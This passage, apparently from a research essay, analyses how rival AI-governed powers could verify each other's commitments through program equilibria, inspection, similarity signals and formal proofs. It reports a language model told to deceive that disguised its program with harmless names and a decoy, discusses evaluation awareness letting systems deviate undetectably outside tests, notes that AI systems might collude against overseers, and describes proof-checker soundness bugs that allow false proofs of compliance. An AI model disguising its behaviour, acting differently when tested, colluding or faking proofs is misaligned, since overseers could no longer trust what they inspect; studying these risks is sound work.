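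Critch shows that this problem goes away when *k* is large enough. Let □ₙφ be the statement that φ has a proof of at most *n* characters, and let *p*(*k*) be a statement about programs with limit *k*. His bounded version of Löb's theorem is:

if ⊢ for all *k*, □_f(k) *p*(*k*) → *p*(*k*), then there is a threshold *k̂* such that ⊢ for all *k* > *k̂*, *p*(*k*).

Here *f*(*k*) is a proof length that must grow fast enough with *k*. In the version that Critch and colleagues use, it only has to grow faster than the logarithm of *k*. This is enough because a proof about a billion-character search only has to include the number one billion, which takes ten digits, rather than every step of the search. Any two programs, even with different limits and designs, will cooperate if their limits are large enough and each keeps the rule whenever it finds a proof that the other does, with some allowance for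 the length of the other's text.

The theorem gives no figure for "large enough", and the search may take far too long. A program that tries strings in alphabetical order, using 50 symbols, would have to go through about 10¹⁷⁰ candidates to find a proof of just 100 characters. Critch and colleagues answer that the theorem holds for any search order. If both programs try the right proof first, they finish in a fraction of a second. Rival powers could therefore send each other proofs along with their programs. Whoever built a system is in the best position to prove things about it, and the other power would only have to check the proof.

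Bounded FairBot rewards only cooperation it can verify, so it does not cooperate with a program whose code is too tangled to check. Critch and colleagues present this as a merit. But Cooper and colleagues point out that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. Bounded FairBot would then treat a power that ran such a network honestly the same way as one that cheated.

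Randomness is less of an obstacle. Critch and colleagues also describe a FairBot that keeps the rule with probability *q* if it can prove that the other program does so with probability at least *q*. If two of these FairBots interact, the probability that both keep the rule is at least 2*q* − 1, or 98% if *q* is 0.99.

### Copying a simulation

Oesterheld proposed the ε-grounded Fair Bot, a program that needs no proofs. With a small probability ε, it keeps the rule unconditionally. Otherwise it runs the other program, giving it the Fair Bot's own text as input, and copies what that program does.

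Suppose both powers submit this program with ε = 0.1. Nine times out of ten, the first power's program runs the second's, which is equally likely to run a fresh copy of the first, and so on. Eventually some copy keeps the rule outright. The copy that ran it then does the same, as does every copy further up the chain, so both powers keep the rule. Let *L* be the expected number of runs in such a chain, including the one at the top. There is always one run, and with probability 1 − ε it starts another chain of the same kind, so *L* = 1 + (1 − ε)*L*, which gives *L* = 1/ε. The chain averages 10 runs when ε = 0.1 and 100 when ε = 0.01.

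A larger ε would save computing time, but it would also give a cheat more undeserved cooperation. Suppose a power submits some other program, which keeps the rule with probability *q* when it faces the ε-grounded one. The ε-grounded program then keeps the rule with probability *c* = ε + (1 − ε)*q*. With the payoffs 3, 2, 0 and −1, a power gains 3 if the other keeps the rule and loses 1 if it keeps the rule itself, so the deviating power expects

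3*c* − *q* = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)*q*.

If ε is below 2/3, this rises with *q*, so the power does best by always keeping the rule, which yields 2. A program that always breaks the rule would receive 3ε, or 0.3 when ε = 0.1. If ε is exactly 2/3, every value of *q* yields 2, and if ε is larger, always breaking the rule yields more than keeping it. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium as long as ε is at most 2/3. The calculation assumes that the deviating program behaves the same way in the simulation as in the real game, which is true in the model because the program receives the same input both times.

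This design can handle a neural network that nobody understands, since it only has to run the network. But against "always break" it still keeps the rule with a small probability ε, and so loses ε on average, while FairBot loses nothing. According to Critch and colleagues, Oesterheld has argued that simulation takes less computation than proof, but they think a well-ordered proof search could be faster.

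### Three or more powers

With three powers, simulations can multiply without end. Suppose each program keeps the rule without running the others with probability ε, and otherwise runs both of them. Each run then starts 2(1 − ε) new ones on average, which is 1.8 if ε = 0.1. The tenth level of simulation would contain about 357 runs on average, and the probability that the process never stops is 8/9. Setting ε to more than one half would prevent this with three powers. With five powers, each run would start 4(1 − ε) others on average, so ε would have to be at least 3/4. In the game between two powers, a power already gains by breaking the rule when ε is that high.

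A program could instead simulate only one of the other powers, chosen at random. Cooper and colleagues give an example of how this can fail. Two powers can each either contribute to everyone's benefit or take a larger benefit for themselves, and a third power can punish either of them. Suppose the third power simulates one of the two and sees it defect. That power may be cheating, or it may be retaliating because its own simulation showed the other one cheating, so the third power cannot tell which of them to punish.

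Their solution gives all the programs the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If the sequence begins 0.52, 0.31, 0.07 and ε is 0.1, the count is 2. If the count is 0, the program acts at once. Otherwise it simulates every program, including itself, on shortened versions of the sequence. In the example, it first gives them a sequence that begins with 0.07, so they count 0 and act at once. It then gives them one that begins with 0.31, so they count 1 and respond to what happened at count 0. Finally, it chooses its own action based on both rounds. Every simulation has a lower count than the program that started it, so the process stops.

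In effect, the programs play an imaginary repeated game before they act. Each program receives the whole history, so it can identify who broke the rule first, and a simulated program has no way to determine whether its round is the last. Cooper and colleagues prove that such programs can sustain any payoffs that a joint lottery over outcomes can produce, as long as every party gets strictly more than the others could limit it to. However, nobody should see the random numbers before the programs are final. If a power knew the count would be 0, it would know that the others were about to act without simulating anything, so it could safely break the rule.

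If each program has only its own private random numbers, simulation cannot reach every outcome in Tennenholtz's folk theorem. It comes much closer to doing so in games where each party's payoff is a sum of separate contributions, one from each party's action. Irreversible projects often don't have this form. For example, if three powers release the same organism, the harm may be no greater than if one does. The powers should therefore probably plan to use a shared source of randomness.

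### Small changes that reverse the outcome

FairBot breaks the rule unless it finds a proof that the other program will keep it. Critch and colleagues compare it with CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection"), which keeps the rule unless it finds a proof that the other will break it. CUPOD never breaks the rule when the other program keeps it, but two CUPODs paired with each other both break it. A proof that both will break the rule would lead both to do so, and Löb's theorem then guarantees that such a proof exists. The table gives the outcomes of several pairings when the proof limits are large.

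| First program | Second program | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FairBot | FairBot | both keep the rule |
| CUPOD | CUPOD | both break it |
| FairBot | CUPOD | FairBot breaks it, CUPOD keeps it |
| FairBot | "always keep" | both keep it |
| CUPOD | "always break" | both break it |

Critch and colleagues think something similar could happen to human institutions. Two organisations that cooperate only because they know too little to predict a betrayal might turn on each other after opening their files. Critch and colleagues advise institutions to adopt a FairBot-like policy before revealing their inner workings. Two AI-governed powers that agreed to inspect each other's systems would do well to follow the same advice, because inspection could make matters worse if each system cooperated unless it predicted a betrayal.

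The third row of the table was a conjecture until Duclaux and colleagues proved it in 2026. Swapping "keep" and "break" everywhere in FairBot's text, including in the statement it tries to prove, produces CUPOD. Duclaux and colleagues designed a formal system in which the same swap turns every proof into another valid proof of equal length. Swapping the two words in both programs must therefore also swap them in the outcome. When FairBot faces CUPOD, the swap turns each program into the other, so the two must take opposite actions. FairBot never keeps the rule with a program that breaks it, so FairBot must break the rule while CUPOD keeps it, which gives FairBot 3 and CUPOD −1.

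Specialists can also misjudge these programs. Critch and colleagues describe one that breaks the rule if it can prove the statement "if I keep the rule, the other will break it". They meant it to pre-empt exploitation, and left readers to show, as an easy exercise, that it keeps the rule with "always keep". Duclaux and colleagues prove that with a large enough limit it breaks the rule against every program. An if-then statement is true whenever its first half is false, so a proof that the program will break the rule also proves the statement above. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists. Three experts published a program of a few lines that does the opposite of what they intended, so a power should hesitate to rely on anyone's intuition about how a conditional commitment will behave.

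### Machine-checked proofs and the question of proof length

Duclaux and colleagues therefore checked their results in Lean, a proof assistant whose small core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms. The work runs to about 159,000 lines, mostly written by AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models, and took about two months. The kernel checked every theorem, so the agents' reliability doesn't matter. Readers still have to trust an existing library of logic and ten further definitions, which specify, for example, what counts as a program and how long a proof is. Similarly, one power could accept a proof written by a rival's AI systems, as long as it ran the checker itself and agreed that the definitions described the real systems.

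Twelve programs make 78 possible pairings, counting each program against itself. Duclaux and colleagues determined the outcome of 69. The other nine depend on an unsolved problem in logic. For example, one program keeps the rule with everyone except CUPOD. When it faces FairBot, it searches for a proof that its opponent is CUPOD, finds none, and keeps the rule. FairBot should then be able to keep the rule too, but it must first prove, in at most *k* characters, that a search through all proofs of up to *k* characters finds no proof that FairBot is CUPOD.

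Such a proof would lead to another of about the same length, showing that the system cannot prove a contradiction in about *k* characters. The system can prove this for any particular length *n*, at least by checking every case. Friedman and Pudlák showed that the length of the shortest such proof must grow at least as fast as some fixed power of *n*, but it is not known whether a proof of about *n* characters exists. If none does, FairBot breaks the rule when it faces a program that was going to keep it.

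This problem affects PrudentBot most. Its second test requires a proof that the other program's search fails, which the original version obtained by moving to a stronger formal system. A version that limits both proofs to *k* characters has to fit this proof within the same limit. Duclaux and colleagues built such a version and could not determine whether it keeps the rule with FairBot, or even with its own copy. FairBot's cooperation with itself does not depend on this open question, which is another reason to prefer FairBot.

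### Whether the robust designs cooperate with each other

Two powers that both want robust cooperation might choose different designs for it. Oesterheld examined four: FairBot, PrudentBot, the ε-grounded program, and a variant of FairBot called CIMCIC, which keeps the rule if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the other's. He showed that every pair of them cooperates and is a program equilibrium. For example, the ε-grounded program is sure to keep the rule if FairBot does, because it either keeps the rule outright or copies FairBot. FairBot keeps the rule if there is a proof that the ε-grounded program will. So if such a proof exists, FairBot keeps the rule, and therefore the ε-grounded program does too. It follows from Löb's theorem that the proof does exist. None of the four cooperates with CliqueBot.

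PrudentBot must be adjusted to cooperate with the ε-grounded program, which sometimes keeps the rule even with "always break" and so would fail PrudentBot's second test. Oesterheld relaxes the test so that the other program need only break the rule against "always break" with probability at least θ. The two then cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε. If one power chose ε = 0.1 and the other θ = 0.95, PrudentBot would break the rule every time, even though both powers had adopted a design meant to secure cooperation. Oesterheld also deliberately ignores limits on proof length, so the doubts about bounded PrudentBot remain.

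Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations of eight programs, among them FairBot, CUPOD and "always break", with the payoffs 3, 2, 0 and −1. Each program could read the other's full text, and a program became more common when it earned more than the average. All 1,000 random starting mixtures ended in full cooperation, and FairBot survived in every one. When they added two hostile programs, one of which breaks the rule only against FairBot, the share that reached full cooperation fell to 97.5%. These results assume that the short consistency proofs do not exist. If FairBot could find the proofs it needs, 95.9% of the original populations would reach full cooperation. The simulations are encouraging, but a handful of powers that each submit one program would not go through generations of selection that remove bad designs.

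*Math for AI safety* calls the FairBot theorem a proof of concept. Barasz and colleagues ask whether their results imply that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, and answer "no, not yet". They describe the perfectly reliable exchange of source code and the possibly intractable computations as the most artificial parts of the model. Still, the theory greatly reduces what separately written systems must have in common. The powers would have to agree on a precise definition of keeping the rule, make breaking it the default when they find no proof, and settle details such as ε and θ in advance. If their systems are neural networks whose behaviour cannot be proved, simulation is the only method left of the two, and each power would have to give its rivals a working copy of the system that makes its decisions.

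## How much of a decision process must be visible

FairBot reads the other power's program and the ε-grounded program runs it, so both need a complete copy. Rival powers will probably show each other less, because a system that decides for a state also contains many of the state's secrets. Even inspectors who received the whole system might understand only part of it. Each power would then have to decide whether to keep the rule with incomplete evidence of what the other will do.

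### How reliable an inspection must be

Suppose two powers face the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, with *T* = 3, *R* = 2, *P* = 0 and *S* = −1, and each inspects the other's decision system before either acts. If a power plans to break the rule, the inspection reveals this with probability *d*. The other power then breaks the rule too, and the cheat receives *P*. If the inspection misses the plan, the cheat receives *T*. An honest power receives *R*, so cheating does not pay if

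*dP* + (1 − *d*)*T* ≤ *R*, which means *d* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*) = 1/3.

An inspection can therefore deter cheating even if it misses two cheats in three. Several weak inspections may be enough. Two that each catch one cheat in five will together catch 36% if they fail independently, but the second adds nothing if it misses the same cheats as the first.

The minimum *d* rises with *T*, the payoff from successful cheating. If a successful betrayal brought a military lead that raised *T* from 3 to 20, *d* would have to be at least 90%. False alarms also raise the minimum. Suppose the inspection wrongly flags an honest system with probability *f*, and its owner keeps the rule anyway and receives −1. Honesty is then worth 2 − 3*f* on average, and cheating is no better than honesty if *d* is at least 1/3 + *f*. An inspector who flagged every system would catch every cheat but would not deter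 cheating, because *d* would have to be at least 4/3, which is impossible for a probability.

A power must also decide whether to trust a partner that has passed the inspection. Let *p* be the probability that this partner is a cheat whom the inspection missed. By keeping the rule, the power expects (1 − *p*)*R* + *pS*. If it refuses the agreement, both powers act freely and it receives *P*. Joining the agreement and keeping the rule is better than refusing if

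*p* ≤ (*R* − *P*)/(*R* − *S*) = 2/3.

With these payoffs, the agreement would be worth joining even if the partner were more likely than not to cheat. The limit is this high because a betrayed power loses only 1. If it lost 100, as it might after a rival's irreversible step, the limit would be 2/102, or about 2%.

The more likely cheating was beforehand, the better an inspection must be to bring *p* below the limit. If the chance of cheating before the inspection was *c*, and no honest system fails the inspection, then *p* = *c*(1 − *d*)/(1 − *cd*). The table gives the smallest detection probability *d* that makes the agreement worth joining.

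| Chance of cheating before the inspection | Betrayal costs 1 | Betrayal costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | no inspection needed | no inspection needed |
| 10% | no inspection needed | 82% |
| 50% | no inspection needed | 98% |
| 90% | 78% | 99.8% |

A good inspection also makes cheating less likely, which moves a power up the table. How much less likely depends on the rival's prize, which the rival has reason to understate. An inspection that catches half of all cheats would deter a rival whose *T* is 3, but not one whose *T* is 20. If betrayal would be catastrophic, a prudent power should therefore aim for the detection rates in the right-hand column.

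### Deviations that leave no trace

No inspection works if a cheat can reduce *d* to zero. A deviation is undetectable if it changes what a power's program does without changing anything the other power can observe. Duclaux and colleagues study such deviations by modifying the program game so that each program receives a belief about the other program instead of its text. The belief lists the programs the other power might have submitted, with a probability for each. A power with full access has a belief that identifies the true program with certainty, while a power with no access has the same belief whatever the other power submits.

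By their definition, a power has undetectable deviations if it can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other power and takes whichever action it wants. This must be possible for every program it might submit and every belief that program might receive. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both powers have undetectable deviations, and nobody randomises, the program equilibria lead to exactly the same outcomes as the Nash equilibria of the original game. The proof is short:

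1. Take any program equilibrium. Let *p* be the first power's program, and let *a*₁ and *a*₂ be the actions that the two programs take.
2. Let *x* be the first power's best action when the second takes *a*₂. Some program *p*′ takes *x* and looks exactly like *p*.
3. If the first power submits *p*′ instead of *p*, the second program receives the same belief as before, so it still takes *a*₂.
4. The first power cannot gain from this switch, because it started in equilibrium. So *a*₁ must already pay as much as *x* does against *a*₂.

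The same argument applies to the second power, so neither can gain by changing its action alone, and *a*₁ and *a*₂ are a Nash equilibrium of the original game. Conversely, every Nash equilibrium of the original game is still a program equilibrium, as it is when the programs can read each other in full. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both powers to break, so the inspections don't change the outcome.

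The argument holds under a weaker condition than the one in the definition. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium if one power could replace its honest program with a single rule-breaking program that looks the same under inspection, even if the inspection would expose every other kind of cheating. This is true even if the other power is completely transparent. Suppose only A has undetectable deviations. By steps 1 to 4, A breaks the rule in every equilibrium without randomising. B would get −1 by keeping the rule and can get at least 0 by always breaking it, so B breaks it as well.

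In black-box testing, inspectors see only how a system responds to the cases they give it. Duclaux and colleagues point out that a power tested this way can deviate undetectably on every input outside the test set. Testing can therefore deter it only if its system cannot distinguish the real decision from a test. They connect this condition to evaluation awareness in current AI systems.

Testing would work quite well if the real votes looked just like the tests. A program that breaks the rule at random in one vote out of 1,000 has about a one-in-three chance of failing at least one of 400 tests, and a 98% chance of failing at least one of about 3,900. But a vote on the most important irreversible project may happen only once and be unlike any of the tests.

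### An experiment with partial transparency

Real inspections will fall between no information and complete information. To study this range, Duclaux and colleagues used the same eight programs and payoffs as in their population simulations. Four of the programs run the other program against test opponents before deciding. One of these keeps the rule if the other program keeps it against "always keep".

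Each program applies its usual procedure to every program that the other might be. It then adds up the probabilities of the programs with which it would keep the rule, and keeps the rule if the total reaches a fixed threshold, which Duclaux and colleagues call caution. If the total is 75%, a program with a caution of 70% keeps the rule and one with a caution of 80% breaks it. FairBot loses its protection against exploitation, because the other power may have submitted one of the programs that make up the remaining 25%.

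The transparency level is the share of the uncertainty about the other program that the observation removes. For *N* equally likely programs it is

*t* = 1 − *H*/log₂ *N*,

where *H* is the average uncertainty that remains, in bits. With eight programs, a power starts with 3 bits of uncertainty. A transparency level of 0.48 leaves 1.56 bits, about as much as if three equally likely programs were still possible.

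Duclaux and colleagues tried two kinds of signal. Behavioural signals tend to mix up programs that act alike against most of the eight opponents, while syntactic signals tend to mix up programs with similar source code. For each kind, they raised the transparency level from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 at several levels of caution. At every step they calculated all the equilibria and repeated the population simulations. The table gives the lowest transparency level at which an equilibrium with full cooperation exists.

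| Caution | Behavioural signals | Syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Cooperation becomes possible abruptly as transparency rises. With behavioural signals and a caution of 0.8, both powers break the rule in every equilibrium at a transparency level of 0.47. At 0.48, an equilibrium with full cooperation appears, and every simulated population reached it. Mutual breaking remains an equilibrium at every level, so transparency does not guarantee cooperation. In three narrow ranges below the thresholds, populations with behavioural signals kept cycling, and both programs kept the rule in only about 20% of encounters.

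Caution corresponds to the limit on *p* derived above. A power that loses 1 if betrayed should keep the rule if it thinks the probability that the other will keep it is at least 1/3, whereas one that loses 100 should require a probability of about 0.98. Duclaux and colleagues did not vary the loss from betrayal, so their results do not include a threshold for the second power. But a caution of 0.98 lies between the last two rows of the table, where the required transparency rises steeply towards complete transparency.

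A library of eight programs is enough to show that a small improvement in inspection can move two powers from no cooperation to full cooperation, and that more cautious powers need to see more. It can't show how much two real powers would need to see, because the thresholds depend on which programs are in the library, and nobody can list every system a rival might build. A clear enough behavioural signal can always distinguish the eight programs, because no two of them act alike against all eight opponents. But a real cheat would write a ninth program that matched FairBot wherever the inspectors looked, and the theorem about undetectable deviations would then apply.

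Even the single threshold may not exist. The table assumes that there are no short consistency proofs, which is unproven. If there are, full cooperation is still possible at high transparency, but at the higher levels of caution it is also possible in some ranges of low transparency, with gaps above those ranges where it is not. Two powers that gradually opened their systems to each other might then lose cooperation for a while before regaining it.

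Duclaux and colleagues instead treat cooperation between AI systems as possible collusion against their overseers, and suggest limiting what the systems can learn about each other. Whatever lets two powers' AI systems trust each other's restraint under a shared decision rule might also help those systems collude against their own governments.

### Cooperation from a single number

Two powers might not need to see each other's systems if they could learn how similar the systems are. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) analyses games in which each program receives a single number that measures the difference between the two programs. A mediator might supply the number, or the powers might know that they built their systems from the same code.

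In one example, each power submits only a threshold, and its program keeps the rule if the observed difference is no greater than that threshold. The observed difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error, drawn separately for each program and uniformly between 0 and 1. Each payoff is 1 higher than in the example above, which leaves the incentives unchanged.

If both powers submit a threshold of 1, there is no gap and the error never exceeds 1, so both always keep the rule. Now suppose the first power lowers its threshold by *x*, where *x* is at most 1/2, in order to break the rule more often. This creates a gap of *x*. The first program keeps the rule if *x* plus its error is at most 1 − *x*, which has a probability of 1 − 2*x*. The second keeps the rule if *x* plus its error is at most 1, which has a probability of 1 − *x*. On the original scale, the same payoff formula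 as for the ε-grounded program gives the first power

3(1 − *x*) − (1 − 2*x*) = 2 − *x*.

It therefore loses *x* by lowering the threshold. It would also end up with less than 2 if it made a larger cut or any increase, so two thresholds of 1 are an equilibrium.

Different errors can give a much worse result. Oesterheld and colleagues also consider a game in which the gain from mutual restraint is 1 instead of 2 and the errors have a single most likely value. They prove that the two thresholds must then be equal and no higher than that value. If the errors follow a normal distribution and both powers submit the same program, the observed difference exceeds that value half of the time, so each power keeps the rule at most half of the time.

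A single number measuring how much two powers' programs differ can be enough to support every outcome that Tennenholtz's folk theorem allows for two parties, if the measure is chosen well. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the number can simply be 0 if both powers submitted the agreed programs and 1 otherwise.

Mutual restraint can be an equilibrium at a much lower level of transparency than the thresholds in the previous table. If a program in the eight-program library could learn only whether the other program is FairBot, that would remove about 0.54 of the 3 bits of uncertainty, a transparency level of 0.18. Yet two FairBots with a caution of 1 would keep the rule with each other and break it with every other program, so mutual restraint would be an equilibrium. Behavioural and syntactic signals need complete transparency to achieve this, because much of what they reveal has no bearing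 on whether the other program will keep the rule. Rival powers should probably care less about how much an inspection reveals than about whether it reveals if the other side will keep the rule.

A mediator who reports that two systems are equivalent must first examine both closely, and a mistake would leave one power exposed. Using a mediator protects the powers' secrets, because they learn less about each other, but it doesn't make the examination easier.

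Similarity also helps the powers choose among equilibria. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a suitable measure of difference rules out the lopsided outcomes the folk theorem allows in symmetric games where each power's payoff is the sum of separate contributions from the two actions. Roughly, only one equilibrium outcome is then efficient, and it gives both powers the same payoff.

Learning to cooperate in this way is harder. When Oesterheld and colleagues had two randomly initialised neural networks take turns learning the best response to each other, the networks generally ended in mutual defection. They reached partial cooperation only after they were first trained to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against randomly generated opponents. Two powers that each trained a system only to do well against the other's current system might therefore miss an equilibrium that both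 would prefer.

### Revealing secrets only to those who reciprocate

An honest power may refuse an inspection because it would also expose a weakness. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023), a later version of the work on conditional revelation mentioned earlier, adapts an example from the study of war. Country 1 offers country 2 a share of a disputed territory, and they fight if country 2 refuses. Country 1 does not know whether country 2's army is strong or weak. Country 2 could let inspectors check, but they would also learn which of two locations is its weak point, and country 1 could then attack it there.

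A numerical example shows why they may end up fighting. Suppose the territory is worth 1 and war costs each country 0.1. Country 2 has an 80% chance of winning if it is strong and a 20% chance if it is weak, so war is worth 0.7 to the strong type and 0.1 to the weak type. Country 1 thinks there is a 10% chance that country 2 is strong. If country 1 offers 0.7, country 2 always accepts and country 1 keeps 0.3. If country 1 offers 0.1, it keeps 0.9 when country 2 is weak and gets 0.1 from a war when country 2 is strong, for an average of 0.82. Country 1 therefore makes the low offer, and a strong country 2 fights.

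The war destroys 0.2, and both countries would gain if country 2 proved its strength and then received an offer of 0.8. But if an attack on the weak point would reduce country 2's payoff by 0.3, country 2 keeps the inspectors out, because a successful inspection would leave it with 0.5, less than the 0.7 it expects from war.

Economists have found that people who can prove their private information often end up revealing all of it, because others assume the worst of anyone who stays silent. DiGiovanni and Clifton show that this need not happen here, since a strong country has a reason to stay silent. With their conditional devices, country 2 would reveal its strength only if country 1's device had already committed country 1 to offer 0.8 and not exploit the weak point.

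In the general version, each party's device checks whether the other devices are the agreed ones, and reveals that party's private information only to parties whose devices match. If all the devices match, the parties use this information to carry out the agreed plan. If one party submits a different device, the others punish it. They still share their information with each other but withhold it from the deviator, which might otherwise use it to soften the punishment. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can achieve any feasible payoffs that give every party at least what it could expect under punishment, given what it knows. The parties no longer need a separate incentive to report honestly, because in the model they can withhold their information but cannot falsify it.

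The last assumption may hold for the size of an army, which inspectors can count, but it is harder to apply to an estimate of a project's value, which is a judgement.

Conditional disclosure also assumes the commitment that an inspection is supposed to establish. Inspectors can't forget the weak point once they have found it, so country 2 must already be sure that country 1's device controls country 1's armed forces. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that current systems lack such abilities, and offer their result as an upper bound on what advanced AI systems could achieve. Conditional disclosure cannot give two powers their first reason to trust each other, though powers that already have a limited way to bind themselves could use it to protect the next, more revealing inspection.

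### Language models that write the programs

Until recently nobody could test these ideas on AI systems that write and read programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, began by measuring how well language models understand such programs. They collected 239 strategies that people had written for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked each model whether each one would cooperate in all ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. They then repeated the test with every name in the code scrambled, to check whether the models were following the logic or relying on helpful names.

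The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, answered correctly for 87.6% of the original programs and 84.2% of the scrambled ones. Several other models scored above 80% when they reasoned step by step. All of them were less accurate at predicting strategies that use randomness. More recent models would probably score higher, but even the 2025 scores suggest that AI systems can judge a short program fairly reliably from its text.

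These scores count missed defectors and false alarms together, so they are not detection rates like those calculated earlier. Whoever wrote the strategies had no reason to hide what the programs do. An inspector could also have answered every question by running the program for ten rounds, which is how Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner established the correct answers. Reading a program's code matters most when nobody can reproduce the situation in which it will finally act.

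In the second part of the study, copies of the model Kimi-K2 wrote programs that played each other in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, two players collect coins on a small grid, and each loses two points whenever the other takes a coin of its colour. A match had ten stages. Before each new stage, each model could study the other's last program and rewrite its own. The programs could also read each other's current code while they played. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some models only to maximise their score, some to maximise it cooperatively, and some to deceive the other player where this would help.

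The deceptive models did not do much better than their opponents, although they took some advantage of the cooperative ones. One planned to use harmless function names and a decoy function that appeared to follow a simple rule to hide that its program looked a move ahead. The final program kept the harmless names but left out the decoy. Anyone who followed the code could still see its real logic, so the deviation was disguised but far from undetectable.

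Programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less later, when the models could rely on the record of earlier play. Powers that vote on a single irreversible step will have no such record, so they would have to depend on inspection. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated the spread of the more successful types of model. In the Coin Game, the plain score-maximisers took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both the cooperative and the deceptive types could persist once they were common, so transparency did not reliably eliminate deception.

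A smaller experiment in the same study comes close to similarity-based cooperation. Without agreeing on a text in advance, two copies of DeepSeek-V3 each wrote a program meant to cooperate if the other's code seemed similar enough. Over ten matches of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After a round in which both cooperated, both cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. CliqueBot would have failed here unless the two texts happened to match. But the instructions encouraged both models to look for reasons to cooperate, and neither was told to imitate a cooperative program and then defect.

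In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had o4-mini read the other player's program, write the best reply it could, and improve that reply using error messages and scores from trial games. The players took turns doing this. They quickly found the best outcome in three simple coordination games, but their results were unstable in a harder game where two agents must gather food together. In all of these games the players did well or badly together, so neither could gain by deceiving the other. The finished programs also did not read each other when they ran, so they could not have responded if a player had changed its program at the last moment. The method therefore doesn't provide the conditional commitment of a program equilibrium.

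Lin and colleagues' reason for using written programs applies directly to AI-governed powers. A neural network may have billions of parameters, and they note that one can rearrange its internal units without changing what it does, so two networks that look completely different may behave identically. Source code is far shorter and much easier for another system to interpret. Duclaux and colleagues also see the gap between their small programs and large neural networks as a major obstacle, and hope that methods for interpreting a network's internal computation will help close it. Meanwhile, a power could have its AI system write a short program that applies the shared decision rule, and let its rivals inspect that program instead of the network. The rivals would learn what the power will do after losing a vote only if the program actually controlled the power's actions.

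## Checking that a decision system follows the rule

A power could give inspectors its complete decision system, including the source code, neural network weights and training data. Inspectors would have to establish separately that this system really makes the power's decisions. Even then, they would have to work out what it will do after losing a future vote. How well they can do this depends mostly on whether people wrote the system's instructions or a training process produced them.

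### Proving what a program will do

Even for ordinary code, there is no general method for checking that a program follows the rule. Rice's theorem, which the logician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns properties of what a program computes, such as "never goes ahead after losing a vote". It states that no algorithm can decide for every program whether the program has such a property, unless all programs have it or none do.

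No algorithm can determine, for every voting program, whether it will always follow the rule. For any program *M*, one can build a voting program that runs *M* for *n* steps before casting its *n*th vote. The voting program breaks the rule on that vote if *M* has stopped by then and follows the rule otherwise, so it breaks the rule at some point exactly if *M* eventually stops. An inspector with a method that worked on every voting program could therefore determine whether any given program stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

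Real votes have a finite number of possible inputs, so inspectors could in principle test them all, but the number can be too large to do so in practice. Three estimates stored as 64-bit numbers, for example, have 2¹⁹², or about 6 × 10⁵⁷, possible combinations.

Inspection can still work despite the theorem, because inspectors need to understand only one program, and an honest power wants them to succeed. Take a program that goes ahead only if the median of three estimates is positive. The median of three numbers is positive only if at least two of them are, so the program never goes ahead when two estimates are negative. This one-line argument covers all 6 × 10⁵⁷ cases. A power that wants to be believed can write its program in a style that makes such proofs easy and supply the proof itself. The others can refuse any program that comes without a proof, although they will then turn away some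 programs that do follow the rule.

Programmers have proved that much longer programs follow their specifications. seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. In 2009 its developers completed a proof that its C code does what a formal specification describes and nothing more. For some processors, they have also proved that the machine code matches the C code, and that no program running on the kernel can read or change another's data without permission. These proofs don't cover leaks through timing.

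The developers report that nobody has found a functional error in the roughly 10,000 verified lines in more than 15 years of testing and use since then. That is their own count, but they also report errors in the unverified parts, including the boot code and the version for multicore processors. Both kinds of code belong to the same project, so the proof probably made the difference. The developers also cite a test by outsiders of CompCert, a compiler with a similar proof. The testers used about six years of processor time on CompCert, and it was the only compiler they tried in which they found no wrong output code.

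A proof of this kind still depends on assumptions about the machine. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists them, including that about 340 lines of low-level ARM code are correct, that 1,200 lines of boot code leave the machine in the right state, and that nobody has tampered with the hardware. An airline or a hospital can usually accept the last assumption because it owns its computers, but a rival power would find it the hardest to accept because the computers belong to the party it distrusts.

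### Errors in the proof checker

Inspectors would run a long proof through a proof checker rather than read it themselves. One such checker is the kernel of Lean, the proof assistant that Duclaux and colleagues used. A checker is sound if it accepts only valid proofs. A soundness bug may let someone get the checker to accept a proof of a contradiction. Because any statement follows from a contradiction, that person could then prove that a program always obeys the vote, even if it doesn't.

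Several such bugs were found within months of each other in 2026. Tristan Stérin used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to search several proof assistants for errors, and found seven ways to make one of them, Rocq, accept a proof of a false theorem. In August, OSV's *CVE-2026-72704* (2026) listed a flaw in how Rocq checks that recursive definitions are legitimate. Red Hat Bugzilla (2026) describes a flaw that allows a proof of a contradiction even though Rocq's report of the proof's assumptions shows nothing wrong. Inspectors would normally rely on that report to see whether a proof used an extra axiom, so they would have been falsely reassured.

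Stérin found no soundness bug in Lean's kernel, but others soon did. The July release notes for Lean (2026) describe one that allowed a malicious program to prove any theorem. The August notes for Lean (2026) describe several more. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found one of these with the company's internal models and reported it, and an OpenAI agent then used it to build two working false proofs.

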